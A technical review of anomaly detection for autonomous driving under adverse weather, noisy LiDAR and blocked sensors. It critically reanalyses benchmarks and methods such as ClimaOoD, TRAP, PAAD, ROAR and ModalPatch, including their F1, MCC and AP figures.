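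The paper also reports that training on ClimaOoD raises average AP by 3.25 percentage points, but the average gain in its results table is 2.9 points. The developers retrained the four detectors and tested each on four existing benchmarks, and AP rose in 14 of the 16 comparisons. All four benchmarks consist mainly of images in good conditions, so the test doesn't show that detectors trained on generated weather do better in real weather.

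Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of weather. The developers trained RbA and RPL on two equally large sets of images, one showing only city streets in clear weather and the other covering every setting and type of weather. On a benchmark of varied road anomalies, the broader set raised RbA's AP from 90.2% to 91.3% and RPL's from 89.8% to 91.1%. Because the broader set added tunnels and motorways as well as rain, either the new settings or the weather could have caused these small gains. On a benchmark of small obstacles, RbA's AP fell slightly, from 98.3% to 98.0%.

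### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Both tests included RPL, and adverse conditions affected it much more in ComsAmy than in ClimaOoD. In ComsAmy, its AP fell by 15.8 percentage points and its FPR95 rose by 17.8. In ClimaOoD, they changed by 1.5 and 0.6 points.

This difference can't come from the share of anomalous pixels, which is 13.02% in ComsAmy and 2.37% in ClimaOoD. A smaller share lowers a detector's AP and leaves its FPR95 unchanged, but RPL has a higher AP and a far lower FPR95 on ClimaOoD.

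Some of the loss that Xia and colleagues attribute to weather is probably due to the landscape, because ComsAmy's clear and adverse photographs show different places. Sandstorms happen in deserts and blizzards in snowy country, and both landscapes look very different from the German cities in the training images. ComsAmy is also harder for RPL in clear weather, with an FPR95 of 43.6% against 6.5% in ClimaOoD. DenseHybrid, a method from 2022, had an FPR95 above 94% on ComsAmy even in clear weather. ClimaOoD reports clear and adverse results separately for each setting, which makes the comparison fairer.

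The weather is also milder in ClimaOoD than in ComsAmy, which has blizzards and sandstorms. One of ClimaOoD's conditions is just cloudy. Its generator follows a map of a street that was visible in the original photograph, so the edges of the road and cars tend to stay clear. The hand-picked test images had to have clear annotations, which would tend to exclude any object that fog or snow had almost hidden.

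ClimaOoD probably understates the problem more than ComsAmy overstates it. Tests on MUAD and on real ACDC images also found large losses, and in MUAD the landscape stayed the same. But none of these benchmarks includes images of the same unknown object on the same road in both dry weather and rain, so there is no reliable figure for the effect of rain alone.

### Training on weather and unknown objects together

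Making a network robust to weather can make it worse at finding unknown objects. Gao and colleagues showed this on ACDC images with generated anomalies. All versions in the table use DeepLabv3+, and the last column shows how well each one segments familiar classes.

| Training | AP | FPR95 | IoU, familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9% | 55.5% | 46.9% |
| Colour changes and blur | 2.1% | 72.8% | 48.6% |
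| PEBAL | 20.7% | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| RPL | 77.8% | 1.2% | 46.4% |
| Unknown objects, colour changes and blur | 80.7% | 1.3% | 46.8% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 82.4% | 1.0% | 54.1% |

Training with colour changes and blur teaches the network to label things correctly even when they look unusual. The network then does the same with unknown objects, and its AP falls to about half the standard figure. (RPL's AP is higher here than in the test by de Jorge and colleagues, so scores are comparable only within each table.)

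To avoid this trade-off, Gao and colleagues paste the outline of an unknown object into the map of a Cityscapes street and have ControlNet draw the whole picture at once. The prompt specifies the place, time and weather. Because the generator draws the object and the rain together, the object's lighting doesn't give it away. They then train the anomaly score u with the loss

L = Σ max(0, λ₁ − (uₒ − uᵢ)) + Σ max(0, λ₂ − (uₒ − u_c)) + Σ max(0, λ₃ + (u_c − uᵢ))

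Here uₒ is the score of a pixel on an unknown object, uᵢ the score of a familiar pixel in the original image, and u_c the score of a familiar pixel in the generated one. The λ values set how large the gaps between scores should be. The first two terms train the network to score unknown objects higher than familiar things in both kinds of image. The third penalises the network if familiar things score higher in the generated weather than in the original image of the same street.

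Both the generated pictures and the new loss seem necessary. When Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Anomaly on the generated pictures with its old loss, its AP on a benchmark of road anomalies rose from 79.7% to 85.5%, but its FPR95 also rose, from 13.5% to 22.4%. With the new loss, AP was 90.2% and FPR95 was 7.5%. Drawing the weather first and adding the object afterwards gave an AP of 89.1%, slightly worse than drawing both in one step.

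The ACDC test is better evidence that generated weather helps than the ClimaOoD experiments are, because its backgrounds are real. However, Stable Diffusion generated both its anomalies and the training pictures, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the generator's style. The results on MUAD make this less likely to explain the whole gain, because a different kind of program rendered those images. On MUAD, a version of the method built on Mask2Former had an FPR95 of 24.7%, compared with 41.2% for Mask2Anomaly. This is a clear improvement, but the detector still flags about a quarter of normal pixels.

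### The 2026 methods and real images at night

Two methods from 2026 have excellent scores on the usual benchmarks, but neither has separate results for bad weather.

RAAS, the method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, needs no extra training. It fills in the outline of the region that Mask2Former labels as road and treats any gap inside as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares the gap with short descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If none matches with a confidence above 0.8, the gap gets a score of 0.99. On 30 validation images of small obstacles, RAAS had an AP of 93.2% and an FPR95 of 0.4%.

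The design of RAAS suggests that rain could cause false alarms and fog could cause missed obstacles. A bright reflection from a puddle could leave a gap in the road region, and RAAS might report the puddle as an obstacle because Cityscapes has no class for puddles. If fog makes a box blend into the asphalt, the road region may cover the box and leave no gap to check. The paper tests neither case.

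LARAD is designed to reduce texture bias. Mu and colleagues made more than 6,000 training images by taking objects already in Cityscapes scenes, such as those at the roadside, and moving them into the road, so that only their position is unusual. A detector trained this way should in theory depend less on appearance and cope better with rain. But LARAD first selects suspicious areas using a softmax score with a low threshold of 0.1, and much of the image could exceed that threshold on a wet night.

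LARAD's average precision on the main benchmark of varied anomalies is 96.6%. Mu and colleagues show two false alarms, a carriage and some distant mountains, which they attribute to textures and layouts missing from the training scenes. If mountains can cause false alarms in good visibility, heavy rain probably can too.

Few papers report separate results for real images of unknown objects in poor light. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) published the 327 obstacle images on which Shoeb and colleagues compared methods. Some show night scenes or snow, but the published scores combine all conditions, so a detector could fail at night and still rank highly. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) tested RbA, Mask2Anomaly and a new video method on images from Indian roads. All three wrongly flagged many ordinary areas, and more at night, but the paper shows this only with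 example images, without counts.

Chan and colleagues collected another 85 obstacle images taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but left them out of their own experiments because they differed too much from the training data. The set is small, but that difference makes it unusually relevant here. The images are available, so testing RAAS and LARAD on them would take little work.

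## Detecting abnormal driving from noisy LiDAR

Detectors of abnormal driving look for movements such as sudden braking or tailgating instead of strange objects. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola et al., July 2025) reports the most extensive test of such a detector on degraded LiDAR data. The detector, TRAP (Trajectory-Reward Guided Adaptive Pretraining), scored about as well on noisy readings as on clean ones, and sometimes better. At least part of this odd result may be due to where the alarm threshold happened to be set.

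### A reward learned from ranked drives

Reinforcement learning trains a program to earn as much reward as possible under a reward function that its developers supply. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its observed behaviour. If a program learns from good drives that a steady speed and a safe gap earn reward, a drive that earns little reward is suspicious. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Oh and Iyengar, 2019) used this idea to find anomalies in recorded movements.

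Inferring a reward function from driving is difficult because many functions can explain the same behaviour, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. For example, a function that gives every action zero reward fits any drive, because it makes all actions equally good. One popular method assumes that an expert takes a path τ with probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the path's total reward, so experts usually choose high-reward paths but sometimes choose worse ones. Bastola and colleagues rejected this method because it assumes that experts are close to optimal, which their simulated drivers are not.

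They used a ranking method instead. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, add increasing amounts of random noise to a program's actions and rank the results, with the noisiest at the bottom. A network then learns a reward for each moment of a drive. If drive i ranks below drive j, and Jᵢ and Jⱼ are their total rewards, the training loss is

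L = −log [ exp(Jⱼ) / (exp(Jᵢ) + exp(Jⱼ)) ]

Suppose the better drive has a total of 3 and the worse one a total of 1. The fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the network swapped the totals, the loss would be 2.13. An all-zero reward cannot satisfy the ranking because it gives every drive the same total.

This stage adds noise to the steering and braking, whereas the later robustness tests add it to the sensor. The ranking relies on the assumption that more noise means worse driving. Brown and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that it may fail in complex settings, and driving seems to be one. A wobble that is harmless on an empty road can cause a crash beside a lorry, so ranking by noise alone may place a harmless drive below a dangerous one.

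### Crash labels and shortened drives

TRAP is trained on labels that record only whether a drive ended in a crash or left the road, not on labels for specific behaviors such as "tailgating". The simulator generates these labels automatically. To get enough drives that ended badly, the team varied the traffic density and added noise to the expert's driving.

A classifier trained on complete drives could learn to recognise only the crash itself. The team therefore cuts a random length off the end of each drive. It then makes several shorter copies of each crash drive, each running from the start to a random point and keeping the crash label. For example, a drive that crashes at step 200 might lose its last 40 steps and then be copied at lengths of 30, 75 and 120 steps. The network has to find early signs of trouble to classify these copies correctly.

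But if the driver's first mistake came at step 100, the 30-step and 75-step copies show ordinary driving with a crash label, which could teach the network to raise false alarms. The team also makes these copies only from crash drives, so short drives in the training set are disproportionately crash drives, and the network could learn to treat short length as a sign of a crash.

The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact language model. At each time step, a small network combines the sensor readings, the car's action and the learned reward into one vector. DistilBERT processes these vectors in order, like words in a sentence, and predicts whether the drive will end badly. In the tests, this prediction serves as the anomaly alarm. Bastola and colleagues also removed the final steps of the test drives so that a visible crash wouldn't make the task too easy.

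### The simulated drives

The data come from MetaDrive, a simulator that gives up realistic images for speed. According to *MetaDrive* (2021), it runs at 300 frames per second with ten other vehicles on the road. The car in TRAP's tests has a virtual LiDAR with 240 beams, plus 12 detectors for lane lines and 12 for the sides of the road. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022) describes MetaDrive's usual LiDAR format, in which each beam gives the distance to the nearest obstacle as a fraction of the 50 m range, so 0 means contact with the car.

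The team trained on 5,000 drives and tested on more than 14,000, each in a different randomly generated scenario. To decide which test drives were anomalous, they applied rules to the simulator's exact records:

- zigzagging, from the curvature of the path over 40 time steps
- sudden braking, from the smoothed acceleration
- sudden turns, from the sideways acceleration
- frequent lane changes or driving between two lanes
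- tailgating, from the distance to nearby vehicles

Some of the limits may be strict. The limit for turns, 0.8 m/s², comes from research on passenger comfort, and a car at 50 km/h exceeds it in any bend with a radius below about 240 m. But the printed formula multiplies speed by the change of heading per frame without dividing by the frame's duration, so it is unclear what limit the team applied.

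### Eight kinds of noise

The team added eight kinds of noise to the LiDAR readings, each at low, medium and high severity. The table shows how far the average reading moved, as a share of the sensor's range. These shares are correct only if the published error sizes use MetaDrive's scale from 0 to 1.

| Noise | What it imitates | Average change, low | Average change, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | Refraction and delay caused by rain | 0.05% | 0.8% |
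| Distance | Errors in measured distance | 0.07% | 0.2% |
| Ambient | Fog, sunlight, dust and humidity | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Spurious | False readings | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| Gaussian | Random error on every beam | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Dropout | Failed readings, set to zero | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| Composite 1 | Precipitation, distance, ambient and spurious | 3.0% | 17.2% |
| Composite 2 | Gaussian, dropout and spurious | 5.1% | 25.5% |

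"High" noise changes the readings by very different amounts depending on its type. With a range of 50 m, high distance noise moves the average reading by about 8 cm. High dropout must set at least 22% of the beams to zero, because no reading can change by more than the full range, and each zero looks like an obstacle touching the car.

High precipitation noise is mild for heavy rain. Its average absolute change (0.0077) is almost equal to its average squared change (0.0073), which can happen only if nearly all the change comes from a few readings that jump across most of the range. The figures are consistent with noise that disturbs about 0.8% of readings, or two beams out of 240. In *MUSES* (2024), a dataset of real driving recordings from several sensors, the average LiDAR scan had 15% fewer points in rain than in clear weather and 34% fewer in fog. These percentages are rough guides because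 the scenes differed too, and snowy scans had slightly more points than clear ones.

### The results

Bastola and colleagues compared TRAP with several standard methods, three of which appear in the table below. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives high anomaly scores to cases that are isolated after few splits. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences, was trained on the same crash labels as TRAP.

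Each cell gives F1 and then MCC.

| Condition | TRAP | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.822, 0.667 | 0.688, 0.592 | 0.611, 0.185 | 0.656, 0.552 |
| High precipitation | 0.831, 0.688 | 0.747, 0.640 | 0.603, −0.075 | 0.611, 0.515 |
| High Gaussian | 0.822, 0.667 | 0.819, 0.710 | 0.619, 0.281 | 0.618, 0.521 |
| High ambient | 0.803, 0.630 | 0.617, 0.101 | 0.611, 0.000 | 0.626, 0.414 |
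| High dropout | 0.877, 0.782 | 0.873, 0.778 | 0.611, 0.000 | 0.611, 0.515 |

TRAP was the steadiest detector, with an MCC between 0.630 and 0.782 across all 24 combinations of noise and severity. Isolation Forest, a far simpler method from 2008, had a higher MCC than TRAP in ten of the 24 and nearly equalled it under high dropout. But Isolation Forest's MCC dropped sharply under high ambient noise, and it fell to 0.042 under high composite 1 noise. The results at medium ambient severity did little to predict this, because Isolation Forest was still ahead of TRAP there, with an MCC of 0.696 against 0.652.

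In clean conditions, TRAP caught 90% of the anomalous drives, compared with 54% for Isolation Forest and 51% for the LSTM. It also raised far more false alarms. Its precision of 0.754 implies it flagged about 23% of normal drives, while Isolation Forest flagged about 2%.

The comparison with Oh and Iyengar's method is weak evidence against the original method. The version that Bastola's team rebuilt had an MCC of −0.491, so its answers were informative but mostly the wrong way round. Reversing every answer would have given +0.491. The team also reports searching for the threshold with the best F1, yet the method's F1 was 0.411, and a threshold low enough to flag every drive would have scored 0.611. Either the search covered too narrow a range or it used different data.

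### What F1 hides

The value 0.611 appears again and again in the results, and the share of anomalous drives explains why. Call that share π. In the clean test, TRAP's recall was 0.902, so it missed 0.098π of all drives. Its precision of 0.754 implies false alarms on another 0.902π × (1/0.754 − 1) = 0.294π. Its accuracy was 0.828, so the two kinds of error together made up 0.172 of all drives:

0.392π = 0.172, so π ≈ 0.44

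A detector that flags every drive as abnormal has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.44, so its F1 is 2(0.44)/1.44 = 0.611. Its MCC is 0 by convention, because the formula gives 0/0 when no drive is labelled normal. The one-class SVM has exactly these F1 and MCC scores at every severity of dropout, ambient noise and both composites, so it was flagging every drive in half of the 24 noise conditions.

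Detectors with the same F1 can differ greatly in usefulness. Under high dropout, the LSTM had an F1 of 0.611, and its MCC of 0.515 shows that it was separating normal from abnormal drives. Together, the two scores imply that it caught a little under half of the anomalies and flagged about 3% of normal drives. The one-class SVM had the same F1 on clean data, but it caught 78% of anomalies and flagged 60% of normal drives. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends MCC for this reason.

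The one-class SVM is useless for detecting abnormal driving when the LiDAR is broken. It detected the sensor degradation rather well, reacting to the fault on every drive, but the test doesn't measure this because its labels describe only the driving.

### Why the scores rise with noise

TRAP's score rises as its sensor data gets noisier, which Bastola and colleagues call unusual. They offer two explanations. The first is that TRAP ignores some irrelevant variation in its input, which could explain a level score but not a rising one. The second is that noise widens the gap between normal and anomalous patterns, making anomalies easier to spot. Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a flat map of complicated data, in which the groups look further apart after they add noise, but such plots can distort the distances between groups. The team ran no ablation, a test that removes one factor at a time,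 to separate the two explanations.

A third explanation is that noise moves all the anomaly scores up or down while the threshold stays put. If the threshold was badly placed to begin with, the shift can improve F1 and MCC even though the detector separates normal from abnormal drives no better than before. The paper gives no recall or false alarm rate under noise, but F1 and MCC together constrain them. With recall R, false alarm rate q and a share f = πR + (1 − π)q of all drives flagged,

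F1 = 2πR / (π + f)

MCC = (R − q) · √[π(1 − π) / (f(1 − f))]

The share π should still be 0.44, because the score for flagging everything stays at 0.611 in the noisy tests. Solving the two equations for Isolation Forest under ambient noise gives the estimates below, with two solutions for the medium row.

| Ambient noise | F1, MCC | Anomalies caught | Normal drives flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.688, 0.592 | 54% | 2% |
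| Low | 0.781, 0.669 | 68% | 5% |
| Medium | 0.834, 0.696 | 87% or 98% | 17% or 29% |
| High | 0.617, 0.101 | At least 97% | More than 90% |

On clean data, Isolation Forest's threshold was too high for a good F1, since it missed almost half of the anomalies. As the noise grew, it flagged more drives, both normal and abnormal. At first the extra correct alarms outweighed the false ones, which apparently explains the published improvement, but at high severity nearly every drive set off the alarm.

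TRAP had the opposite problem on clean data, where it flagged 23% of normal drives. Its scores under high dropout best fit a recall of about 87% and a false alarm rate of about 9%. If so, TRAP missed slightly more anomalies as the LiDAR failed (13% instead of 10%) but raised far fewer false alarms. A lower threshold for calling a drive normal might have had the same effect on clean data, and the clean AUROC of 0.90 is consistent with this. These estimates are sensitive to rounding, though. Catching every anomaly while flagging 22% of normal drives would give the same F1 and an MCC of 0.781, just short of the published 0.782. The paper's scores barely distinguish these two possibilities, although the difference would matter a great deal to a passenger.

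Reporting the threshold-free AUROC for each kind of noise would help settle the matter. *STGAD*, a study of general time-series detectors, shows what a threshold effect can look like. On one spacecraft dataset, stronger noise during training raised the F1 of the TranAD detector from 0.90 to 0.95, while its AUROC stayed at 0.99.

TRAP may also be steady because much of its input stays clean. The noise affects only the 240 LiDAR beams, not the lane and roadside detectors or the car's own actions, which are also inputs. Sudden braking still shows up in the brake command, and frequent lane changes still show up in the lane detectors, however bad the LiDAR is. TRAP's scores were identical to three decimals at all three severities of Gaussian noise, although high severity moved the average reading by about 0.9 m. The LSTM's scores were identical at all three severities of dropout. This suggests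 that exact LiDAR distances had little effect on the models' decisions. A simple check would be to run TRAP without LiDAR. If its MCC stayed near 0.67, the noise test would be weak evidence of robustness to bad LiDAR data.

Some of the baseline figures are also doubtful. Low distance noise moved the average reading by only about 3.5 cm, yet the LSTM's F1 fell from 0.656 to 0.611 and a supervised autoencoder's fell from 0.370 to 0.051. Zeroing more than a fifth of the beams then made neither method worse. Sensor noise can hardly explain this pattern. More likely, the clean and noisy results for these two methods come from different training runs or settings, in which case the apparent harm from noise isn't real.

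### What the test leaves out

The test used no data from a real sensor in real rain. It did not include cameras, and its severity levels have no physical units. It is unclear from the paper whether the team added sensor noise to the training drives, which would make the test easier.

The simulation drops each beam independently, but mud or a broken laser removes a whole block of neighbouring readings. Such a block could include every reading from a tailgated car, while random dropout would leave most of them.

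Sensor noise would also change how a real car drives. In TRAP's test, the share of anomalous drives stays at 44% in all conditions, so the noise seems to affect only the detector. *Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a car that acts on false readings. Random errors of up to 2 units in the gap the car perceived made its speed and acceleration spiky. A car with a noisy LiDAR may therefore start to drive abnormally, and an alarm about its driving would then be correct.

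The 44% share of anomalous drives is unrealistic. If only 1% of drives were anomalous and TRAP kept its recall and false alarm rate on clean data, then out of 10,000 drives it would catch 90 of the 100 anomalies and raise about 2,290 false alarms. Its F1 would fall from 0.82 to 0.07. Isolation Forest has a lower false alarm rate and would have an F1 of about 0.28, so the ranking of the two would reverse. A lower share of anomalies does not always reduce F1 this much. *How Much Does Fusion Design Matter* reports a similar calculation for a traffic anomaly detector, whose F1 falls only from 0.912 to 0.759 when the share of anomalous cases drops from 25% to 1%.

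The team also trained TRAP on drives from which it had removed some kinds of abnormal driving. TRAP had an F1 of 0.732 to 0.871 and beat Isolation Forest in three of the four versions. This is some evidence that TRAP can flag kinds of abnormal driving absent from its training data, but the team didn't combine this test with sensor noise.

### Other noise tests from 2025 and 2026

No independent replication of TRAP seems to exist. Other recent tests use different data and detectors, and in most of them noise made detection worse.

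*How Much Does Fusion Design Matter* reports the steepest fall in performance. Its detector combines an LSTM with a network that models relations between vehicles. The researchers added errors to the recorded speeds, recalculated acceleration from the altered speeds and kept the alarm thresholds fixed. In the table, σ is the size of the error in km/h. Independent errors are new at every time step, while lasting errors carry over 90% of their value from one step to the next.

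| σ (km/h) | F1, independent errors | F1, lasting errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.767 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.448 |

The effect on acceleration probably explains the difference between the columns. Acceleration is the change in speed over one second, so a lasting error mostly cancels out. If σ measures the overall spread in both cases, independent speed errors of 5 km/h cause acceleration errors of about 2.0 m/s², but lasting ones cause only 0.6 m/s². An error of 2 m/s² is as large as the deceleration in fairly firm braking. For a detector that uses acceleration, a test may thus be too harsh if it draws fresh noise at each step and too easy if it uses a constant offset.

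Some detectors work by predicting where vehicles will go and flagging large prediction errors, so tests of trajectory predictors are relevant too. *Mind the Noise* (2026) adds position errors to detected objects, with a standard deviation of 0.001 times the distance, or 5 cm at 50 m. It uses the same rule for errors in speed and heading. *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise* (2026) applies the rule in m/s and radians, so the heading error at 50 m is 0.05 radians, or nearly 3 degrees. Predictions by DeMo++, a recent model that accounts for interactions between vehicles, got worse under this kind of noise. A detector built on such a model would probably make larger prediction errors on normal drives and raise more false alarms.

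*A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) added Gaussian noise to the measured positions and movements of vehicles on two American motorways and found that prediction performance declined gradually. Predictions of lane changes suffered more than predictions of staying in lane, because a lane change begins with a slight sideways movement that noise can easily hide. Early warnings of dangerous lane changes depend on the same movement.

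Researchers also use "robustness" for things other than bad sensor data. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks how prediction errors develop over time, and its alarms stay reliable when very large errors are common. This reliability concerns the statistics of the errors and doesn't test what happens when LiDAR beams fail. *Communication-aware dynamic graph learning for V2X misbehavior detection* tests a detector of false radio messages between vehicles by adding Gaussian noise to features that the software has already calculated. The paper states that this doesn't represent errors in a particular onboard sensor, because real errors would pass through every earlier stage of processing. TRAP adds noise one stage earlier, to the LiDAR readings, but those readings are already clean distances to the nearest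 obstacle, which a real car would first have to extract from an incomplete scan affected by rain.

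## Anomaly detection with blocked or missing sensors

Noisy LiDAR readings still contain some information about the road, but a fully covered sensor provides none. Suppose mud is equally likely to hit a lens whether or not a box lies ahead. By Bayes' rule,

P(hazard | blocked) = P(hazard)

If the chance of a hazard was 1% before mud blocked the camera, it is still 1% just afterwards, because the blocked image is evidence of neither danger nor safety. However, the car keeps moving and receives no new evidence, so that estimate soon goes out of date.

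A detector can respond to a blocked sensor in three ways. It can raise an alarm at once, which is cautious but causes a false alarm for every wet leaf or splash from a lorry. It can rely on what the sensors recorded just before the blockage. Or it can rely on other sensors, if they cover the same area and still work.

### How long a memory stays useful

As in the stop-sign study, the stopping distance is the distance the car covers before and during braking:

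d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. If the road was clear for D metres when the sensors went blind, the car can continue for at most (D − d) / v seconds before it must start to stop.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a delay of 0.5 seconds needs 43 m to stop on a dry road, assuming it brakes at 6 m/s². With 100 m of clear road, it can rely on its memory for up to 2.8 seconds. On a wet road, assuming it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs 77 m to stop, and the limit falls to 1.2 seconds. The limit is shorter still if another vehicle or a pedestrian could move into the road.

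### PAAD, a detector without memory

Two related detectors for farm robots show what memory adds. Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion*, built PAAD for a small robot that drives between rows of maize at about 0.6 m/s. Leaves often cover its camera or its LiDAR. The anomalies are failures that require a human to rescue the robot, and PAAD tries to predict them over the next ten time steps, or about 1.8 m of travel. It has three inputs:

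- a colour image from the front camera
- 1,081 distances from a LiDAR that scans one horizontal plane
- the robot's planned path, drawn as a curve on a blank image from the camera's viewpoint

Separate networks convert each input into a list of features. PAAD then combines the camera and LiDAR features through attention, a method that calculates how much weight each item in a set should get. The network derives a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector from each sensor's features. The weight that sensor i gives to sensor j is

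wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √n) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √n)

where n is the length of the vectors. The output is the average of the value vectors with these weights. If the exponent is 2 for the LiDAR and 0 for the camera, the LiDAR gets a weight of 0.88 and the camera 0.12. Training should teach the network to produce weights like these when a leaf covers the camera.

The full detector had an AP (reported as PR-AUC in the paper) of 0.83, compared with 0.78 for the camera alone and 0.67 for the LiDAR alone. Replacing attention with a plain network lowered AP to 0.79. These scores cover all the test data, so they are only indirect evidence that attention helps when a sensor is blocked.

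A second test, on recordings from another 1.3 km of driving, included a simple rule that raises an alarm almost as soon as the LiDAR is blocked. The rule reported an anomaly when objects within 0.3 m blocked 85% of the LiDAR's forward view. Over 550 m of dense weeds, it detected two of eight failures and raised more than 40 false alarms. PAAD detected seven and raised eight false alarms, which is still about one every two minutes at 0.6 m/s. Both required three high scores in a row, at ten scores a second, so the shortest blockages were unlikely to trigger either one.

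Ji and colleagues concede that PAAD cannot avoid false alarms when leaves block both sensors. One likely reason is that a leaf pressed against the robot looks much like a collision with a plant. If so, blockage by leaves is related to failure in the training data, unlike blockage by the mud or the box.

### ROAR, a detector with memory

Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*, designed ROAR for the case in which every sensor is blocked. It has the same inputs as PAAD, plus a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next. Each step works like this:

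1. The feature networks process the path, the camera image and the LiDAR scan.
2. Two small networks estimate the probability that the camera and the LiDAR are blocked.
3. Attention combines four items: the old hidden state, the path, the camera features and the LiDAR features.
4. One of the attention outputs becomes the new hidden state, and all of them go into the prediction of failure.

In simplified form, the update is

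new state = w₁·(old state) + w₂·(path) + w₃·(camera) + w₄·(LiDAR)

where the weights add up to one. The query that determines these weights comes from the networks that estimate blockage. When both sensors are blocked, ROAR can therefore put most of the weight on the old state and preserve what it knew. When the view is clear, it can replace the old state with fresh data.

The blockage networks needed labelled examples. The researchers labelled a LiDAR scan as blocked if the median distance across its central 215 degrees was below 0.3 m. A program labelled the images using their sharpness and pixel variation, and the researchers corrected its mistakes, such as clear views labelled as blocked because of glare. ROAR doesn't need these labels once it is in use.

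### The test of total blockage

The evidence on total blockage consists of a few example sequences. In one, both sensors were briefly blocked although the path was clear. PAAD and a version of ROAR whose hidden state the researchers had reset to zero both predicted a failure, but the complete ROAR did not. Since the two versions of ROAR are otherwise the same network, the retained hidden state must have prevented the false alarm.

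In another sequence, the researchers artificially blocked both sensors for the last three frames. PAAD again predicted an imminent failure, although the path was clear. ROAR tolerated the blockage at first, but its predicted probability of failure rose as the blockage continued. This rise is broadly correct, because the robot had less and less of the previously observed path ahead of it.

Three frames cover only about one second, since the dataset has three frames per second. The robot moves 0.6 m in that time, while a car at 50 km/h moves 14 m. The training sequences were eight frames long, or less than three seconds, so it is unclear how well ROAR retains older information. Neither example had an obstacle behind the blockage, so the examples show that memory can prevent a false alarm, but not whether it also makes ROAR miss real failures.

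The scores on the whole test set, averaged over five training runs, show a smaller benefit.

| Detector | AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 0.800 | 0.639 |
| PAAD | 0.790 | 0.604 |
| ROAR without hidden state | 0.766 | 0.542 |
| ROAR without blockage estimates | 0.762 | 0.644 |
| ROAR with camera only | 0.758 | 0.574 |

ROAR's AP is only 0.01 higher than PAAD's, perhaps because total blockage is rare in the test data. Removing the hidden state lowers ROAR's AP by more than that, but PAAD has no hidden state either and still beats the reduced version. Part of the drop may therefore come from removing a component that the rest of the network was designed around. The camera-only version comes within about 0.03 of PAAD without a LiDAR, which is encouraging for cheap robots. The hidden state also adds almost no running time, since ROAR and PAAD both take about 5 milliseconds per prediction.

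These numbers don't apply to cars. A robot at walking pace or below can stop almost immediately, and few things move between rows of maize. ROAR also learns from labelled failures, which are far easier to collect in a crop row than on a road.

### Memory in car perception

Researchers have tested memory on car data mainly for detecting familiar objects. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) gives existing detectors a module that stores features from the last six frames. When a camera or LiDAR frame is missing, the module predicts the missing features from the stored ones. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is and gives uncertain features less weight when it combines data from the sensors.

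The module was tested on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, with camera and LiDAR frames deleted at random. With 30% of each sensor's frames missing, it raised the mean average precision (mAP) over object classes of four detectors by 11 percentage points on average. The mAP of one detector, CMT, rose from 43% to 59%, compared with 70% when no frames were missing.

Frames were deleted independently, so even at the highest rate tested, 50%, a gap lasted only two frames on average, whereas mud can stay on a lens for the rest of the journey. A fairer test would use longer gaps, such as the runs of consecutive faulty frames in the fault-simulation toolkit described in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026).

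Filling gaps this way carries the same risk for an anomaly detector as a frozen frame. If a sofa falls off a lorry during the gap, the predicted features will not reflect it, so the detector will probably report a normal road.

### Relying on other sensors

Fusion means combining data from several sensors. Many systems convert camera and LiDAR features to a shared overhead map of the scene and run one detector on it. According to *ReinSeg* (2026), researchers now also use camera-LiDAR systems to find small obstacles and unknown objects, but most tests of fusion with missing sensors still measure how well systems detect familiar objects.

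Early detectors that combined LiDAR and cameras were much less redundant than their two types of sensor suggested. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) tested three of them on nuScenes. TransFusion, the best of the three, had a mean average precision (mAP) of 66.9% with all sensors and 64.4% with only the front camera and the LiDAR. With all LiDAR points removed, its mAP fell to zero, although all six cameras still worked. By comparison, DETR3D, which uses only cameras, had an mAP of 34.9%.

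Another test deleted every LiDAR point from about half of the objects, as can happen with black cars in rain. TransFusion's mAP fell by roughly half, to 34.6%, even though the objects were still visible in the camera images. The model relied so heavily on LiDAR that the camera was hardly a backup. The benchmark proposes a sensible minimum standard, that a fusion detector with one failed sensor should do no worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone.

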